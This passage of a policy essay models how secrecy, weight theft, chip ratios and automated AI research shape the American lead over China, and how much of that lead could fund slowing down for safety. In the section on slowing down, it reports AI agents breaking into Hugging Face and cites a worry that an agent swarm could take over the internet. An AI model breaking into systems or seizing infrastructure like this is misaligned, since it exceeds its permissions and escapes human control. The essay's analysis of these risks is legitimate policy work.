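The rule also fails when progress comes from one large breakthrough instead of many small ones. Suppose American laboratories are ten months ahead and find a technique worth ten times as many chips, the highest estimate for reasoning models. If it leaks after four months and Chinese laboratories can apply it immediately, they reach the level that American laboratories passed four months earlier. The lead falls to four months and takes another six to return to ten. If the technique stays secret for 15 months, the lead grows to 15 months, and if it never leaks, the lead grows to 20.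 Between the tenth month and the twentieth, each extra month of secrecy adds a month to the lead. Aschenbrenner's argument for secrecy is strongest for breakthroughs of this kind, provided that outsiders can't infer them from the product.

### What stolen weights are worth

If China steals the best American model, it closes the gap at once, but only for that model. If China is ten months behind and steals a model on the day it is finished, the lead falls to zero, then grows by a month every month as the American laboratory builds better models. After ten months, Chinese laboratories can make a model as good as the stolen one themselves, and the lead is back to ten months. A theft every six months would keep the lead between zero and six months.

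The lead might recover more slowly than this, because the stolen model would help Chinese laboratories build their next one. They could train on its complete reasoning and use it to do research.

But China would have to run a stolen model on its own chips. With a tenth as many chips as the US, it could run about a tenth as many copies. In the AI Futures Project's model, 1,000 times as many researchers speed up progress 25-fold. If the speedup follows the same curve at smaller numbers, 100 times as many would speed it up between eight- and ninefold. So with the same model and a tenth as many AI researchers, China would progress at about a third of the American pace, and its shortage of chips for experiments would slow it further. This is why, in the group's scenario, China steals American model weights but never fully closes the gap.

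China is better placed to run a stolen model than to train a new one. Somala argued in *Ban the H20* that American controls focused on training hardware and overlooked chips that are good at running models, and that Chinese companies run models efficiently. Copies of a model can also run in separate data centres, whereas training a leading model takes a large cluster.

Some uses of a stolen model need few copies. A model the size of Kimi K3.1 Pro fits in the memory of 35 H100s, so China could run a thousand copies on 35,000, less than 1% of its chips. A thousand copies might be plenty for a hacking campaign. A chip advantage therefore protects the American lead in AI research much better than it protects against a stolen model used as a weapon.

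### Three dates

The relative importance of chips and secrecy depends on when AI progress becomes decisive, defined here as the point when AI systems start doing most AI research. Leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic expect full automation of this research by 2028, according to the Institute for Progress. A simple model from February 2026, listed in METR's *Notes*, predicts that AI will do 99% of it in about 2032.

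The table applies the formula to three dates, again assuming that effective compute grows 15-fold a year. The four-month delay is about how long recent techniques took to reach the other country, and the 12-month delay assumes that security works. The 2028 ratio is the current ratio between the top five developers on each side. The 2030 ratios are the highest and lowest of Rhodium Group's forecasts, and the equal ratio after 2035 is an assumption.

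| When progress becomes decisive | US-to-China compute ratio | Lead if techniques leak after 4 months (months) | Lead if they leak after 12 months (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2028 | 10 | 12 | 15 |
| Around 2030, with loose controls and fast Chinese production | 3 | 6 | 10 |
| Around 2030, with strict controls and slow Chinese production | 17 | 14 | 17 |
| After 2035, with equal compute | 1 | 2 | 5 |

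These figures leave out distillation, which probably takes three to six months off the lead while it continues.

If progress becomes decisive before 2028, the United States will have the advantage in chips, but security will almost certainly come too late. Even an emergency effort starting now would not bring model weights to security level 5 before December 2027. Chinese laboratories would be a year behind on techniques at the end of 2027 only if American secrecy started working immediately. Chinese chip production can't change much in that time. After subtracting the effect of distillation, the lead would be about six to nine months, and the main danger would be theft of the decisive model. Emergency security would help more by preventing that theft than by protecting techniques, which could add three months to the lead.

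Policy has the most influence on the lead around 2030. The lead varies by about eight months across the range of compute ratios, while lengthening the delay from four months to 12 adds about three months. Washington controls only part of the range in compute ratios, because much of it depends on Chinese factories. Level 5 security for model weights could be ready by then if laboratories soon start the construction work, which is slow. If it isn't ready, one theft could temporarily erase even a 14-month lead.

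*Chip production policy won't matter as much as you'd think* argues that industrial policy for chips comes too late if AI takes off soon, and that if progress is gradual, who makes the chips matters little because the technology will spread anyway. This omits the intermediate case, in which a factory started today would be running by the time it was needed. The argument also applies less to export controls, which take effect much sooner than a new factory.

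The AI Futures Project thinks strict enforcement could preserve the US compute advantage until 2035, but after that the United States may no longer have more compute than China. With equal compute, any lead would come from techniques. Secrecy might then matter more than the table suggests, because compute can hardly keep growing fivefold a year; nine more years at that rate would multiply it by about two million. If compute only doubled each year while algorithms still improved threefold, a 12-month delay would give a lead of seven months instead of five.

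Laboratories would also have had a decade to improve their security. But if China had twice as much compute as the United States, a 12-month delay at the table's growth rates would leave the United States less than two months ahead. With a four-month delay, China would lead. Chinese laboratories could also keep secrets by then, and American laboratories might be the ones to benefit from leaks.

### When AI does the research

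AI already seems to be speeding up its own development. METR studied Anthropic from the inside and estimated that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to three times. It attributed most of the acceleration to AI, as Zvi Mowshowitz recounts in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR found no bottleneck that would stop further acceleration, but Anthropic redacted that part of the analysis. Epoch AI had seen no speedup by August, possibly because the clearest evidence comes from unreleased models.

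OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* has since reported the company's pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, in this case OpenAI's own code. The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for the model that began producing major mathematical results. If these figures use natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability the models assigned to the correct next word fragment rose from 37% to 40% and then to 47%.

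Pretraining loss began to fall much faster in 2026, but this is a poor measure of the speedup in AI as a whole. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz points out that pretraining barely improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, so the acceleration followed an unusually slow period for pretraining. OpenAI's progress in those years came mainly from post-training and reasoning, which pretraining loss doesn't capture. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the curve's shape is partly an artefact of measurement. OpenAI attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, and in smaller part to automation, but it thinks AI could produce an avalanche of fundamental advances in pretraining as soon as 2027.

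If effective compute grew twice as fast in both countries, a tenfold compute advantage would give a lead of five months instead of ten. Chinese models would be just as far behind in capability, because each month would bring twice as much progress, but people would have half as long to react. A lead that is shrinking in months may therefore not be shrinking in capability.

Automated research could speed up algorithmic progress without producing more chips. If algorithms improved ninefold a year while compute still grew fivefold, a tenfold advantage in compute would give a lead of about seven months, and a year of secrecy would add another seven, so secrecy would matter about as much as chips. This is close to Aschenbrenner's view, although the AI systems would still need chips to do the research.

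Both calculations assume that China speeds up at the same time. If American laboratories automated their research first and kept the techniques secret, China would continue at the old pace until it automated its own research ten months later. The lead would still be ten months, but in that time American models would have made progress that would previously have taken 20 months. China might then speed up less than the US did, because it would have fewer chips to run its AI researchers, and in that case the lead would grow.

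It is also possible that none of this happens. The Institute for Progress notes that full automation may be only enough to sustain the current rate of progress. Data shortages could slow progress, or gains in fields where computers can check the answers, such as mathematics, might not carry over to messier work.

### How much slowing the lead could pay for

A country that is ahead can slow down to make its systems safer. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei argued that an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities would greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. He worried about how fast AI had begun to improve itself and about the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. He thought a more capable swarm of agents might be able to take over the entire internet within six to 12 months.

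In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei proposes legal speed limits, rather than a halt, to prevent AI from improving itself without human involvement. According to The Indian Express article *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he accepts that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over China, so he supports chip controls and stronger protection against theft and distillation. Kumari's *AI slow down* (2026) reports that President Trump opposes slowing down because the United States might lose its lead.

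If China kept going at its own pace, the US could use a nine-month lead to pause for nine months or to go at half speed for 18 months. Either would give American laboratories nine extra months for safety work and leave the two countries level at the end.

ChinaTalk argues that the United States could slow down more than this because Chinese laboratories depend on American ones. Suppose Chinese laboratories can match a new American model in six and a half months by copying and following, but would be 13 months behind on their own. If American progress stopped, they would draw level after six and a half months and then have nothing newer to copy, so they would need 13 months to pull ahead. If American laboratories worked at half speed instead, Chinese laboratories would need 26 months to pull ahead, which would give the American ones 13 extra months for safety. The lead would therefore cover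 about one year of the "extra year or two" Amodei wants. Even that year is uncertain, because an eightfold compute advantage could explain a nine-month lag without any copying.

Limits on compute would shorten the American lead by a smaller proportion than they reduce compute. If American laboratories gave up half of their compute, a ten-month lead would shrink to seven months. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that concrete safety proposals would take up perhaps 1 to 2% of compute. A 2% reduction would shorten the lead by only about three days.

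Limiting the growth of American compute would reduce the US lead much more than a one-time cut. If American compute stayed constant while China's grew fivefold a year, a tenfold advantage would disappear in 17 months. Limiting automated research could also reduce the lead, because a Chinese laboratory that later automated its own research would progress faster than the American ones.

American companies could instead keep building new models at full speed but release them later, which would give them more time for testing. If they delayed release by another six months, Chinese laboratories would have to wait six months longer to distil the models. ChinaTalk expects this to preserve the true gap and perhaps widen it. But the most capable models would keep improving just as fast, and that pace is what worries Amodei. The companies would also hold unreleased models for longer, which would give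 thieves more reason to steal them.

A second extra year would probably require China to slow down too. AEI's *The US Can Slow Down AI and Stay Ahead of China* (2026) says that Washington needs to make a serious effort to secure Chinese restraint. If both countries worked at half speed, a ten-month lead would become 20 months, though the gap in capability would stay the same. That would appeal to the leader, but Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that Beijing will not accept a deal that makes it permanently second. To encourage a mutual deal, he wants the United States to be ready to threaten "throttling", his term for holding China back.

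Qian doubts that Americans would ever consider their lead large enough to let them slow down. People in Washington told her that stricter controls would make the United States more comfortable with slowing down, but nobody could say how far ahead it would have to be. She thinks the fear of China comes less from benchmarks than from advantages that people exaggerate, such as China's electricity supply or its plans for AI. Since there is always another advantage to worry about, "get ahead first" could become a permanent argument against regulation. Amodei advises keeping the lead as large as possible, which leaves open when to start using it.

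Governments could avoid this problem by deciding in advance what would make them slow down. The Institute for Progress proposes thresholds for risky kinds of automated research. When a company crossed one, the government would encourage it to move people and compute to safety work or to new uses of existing AI. The US government could set such thresholds without first agreeing on how long a lead is long enough, though it would still have to decide how many months of its lead it was willing to give up.
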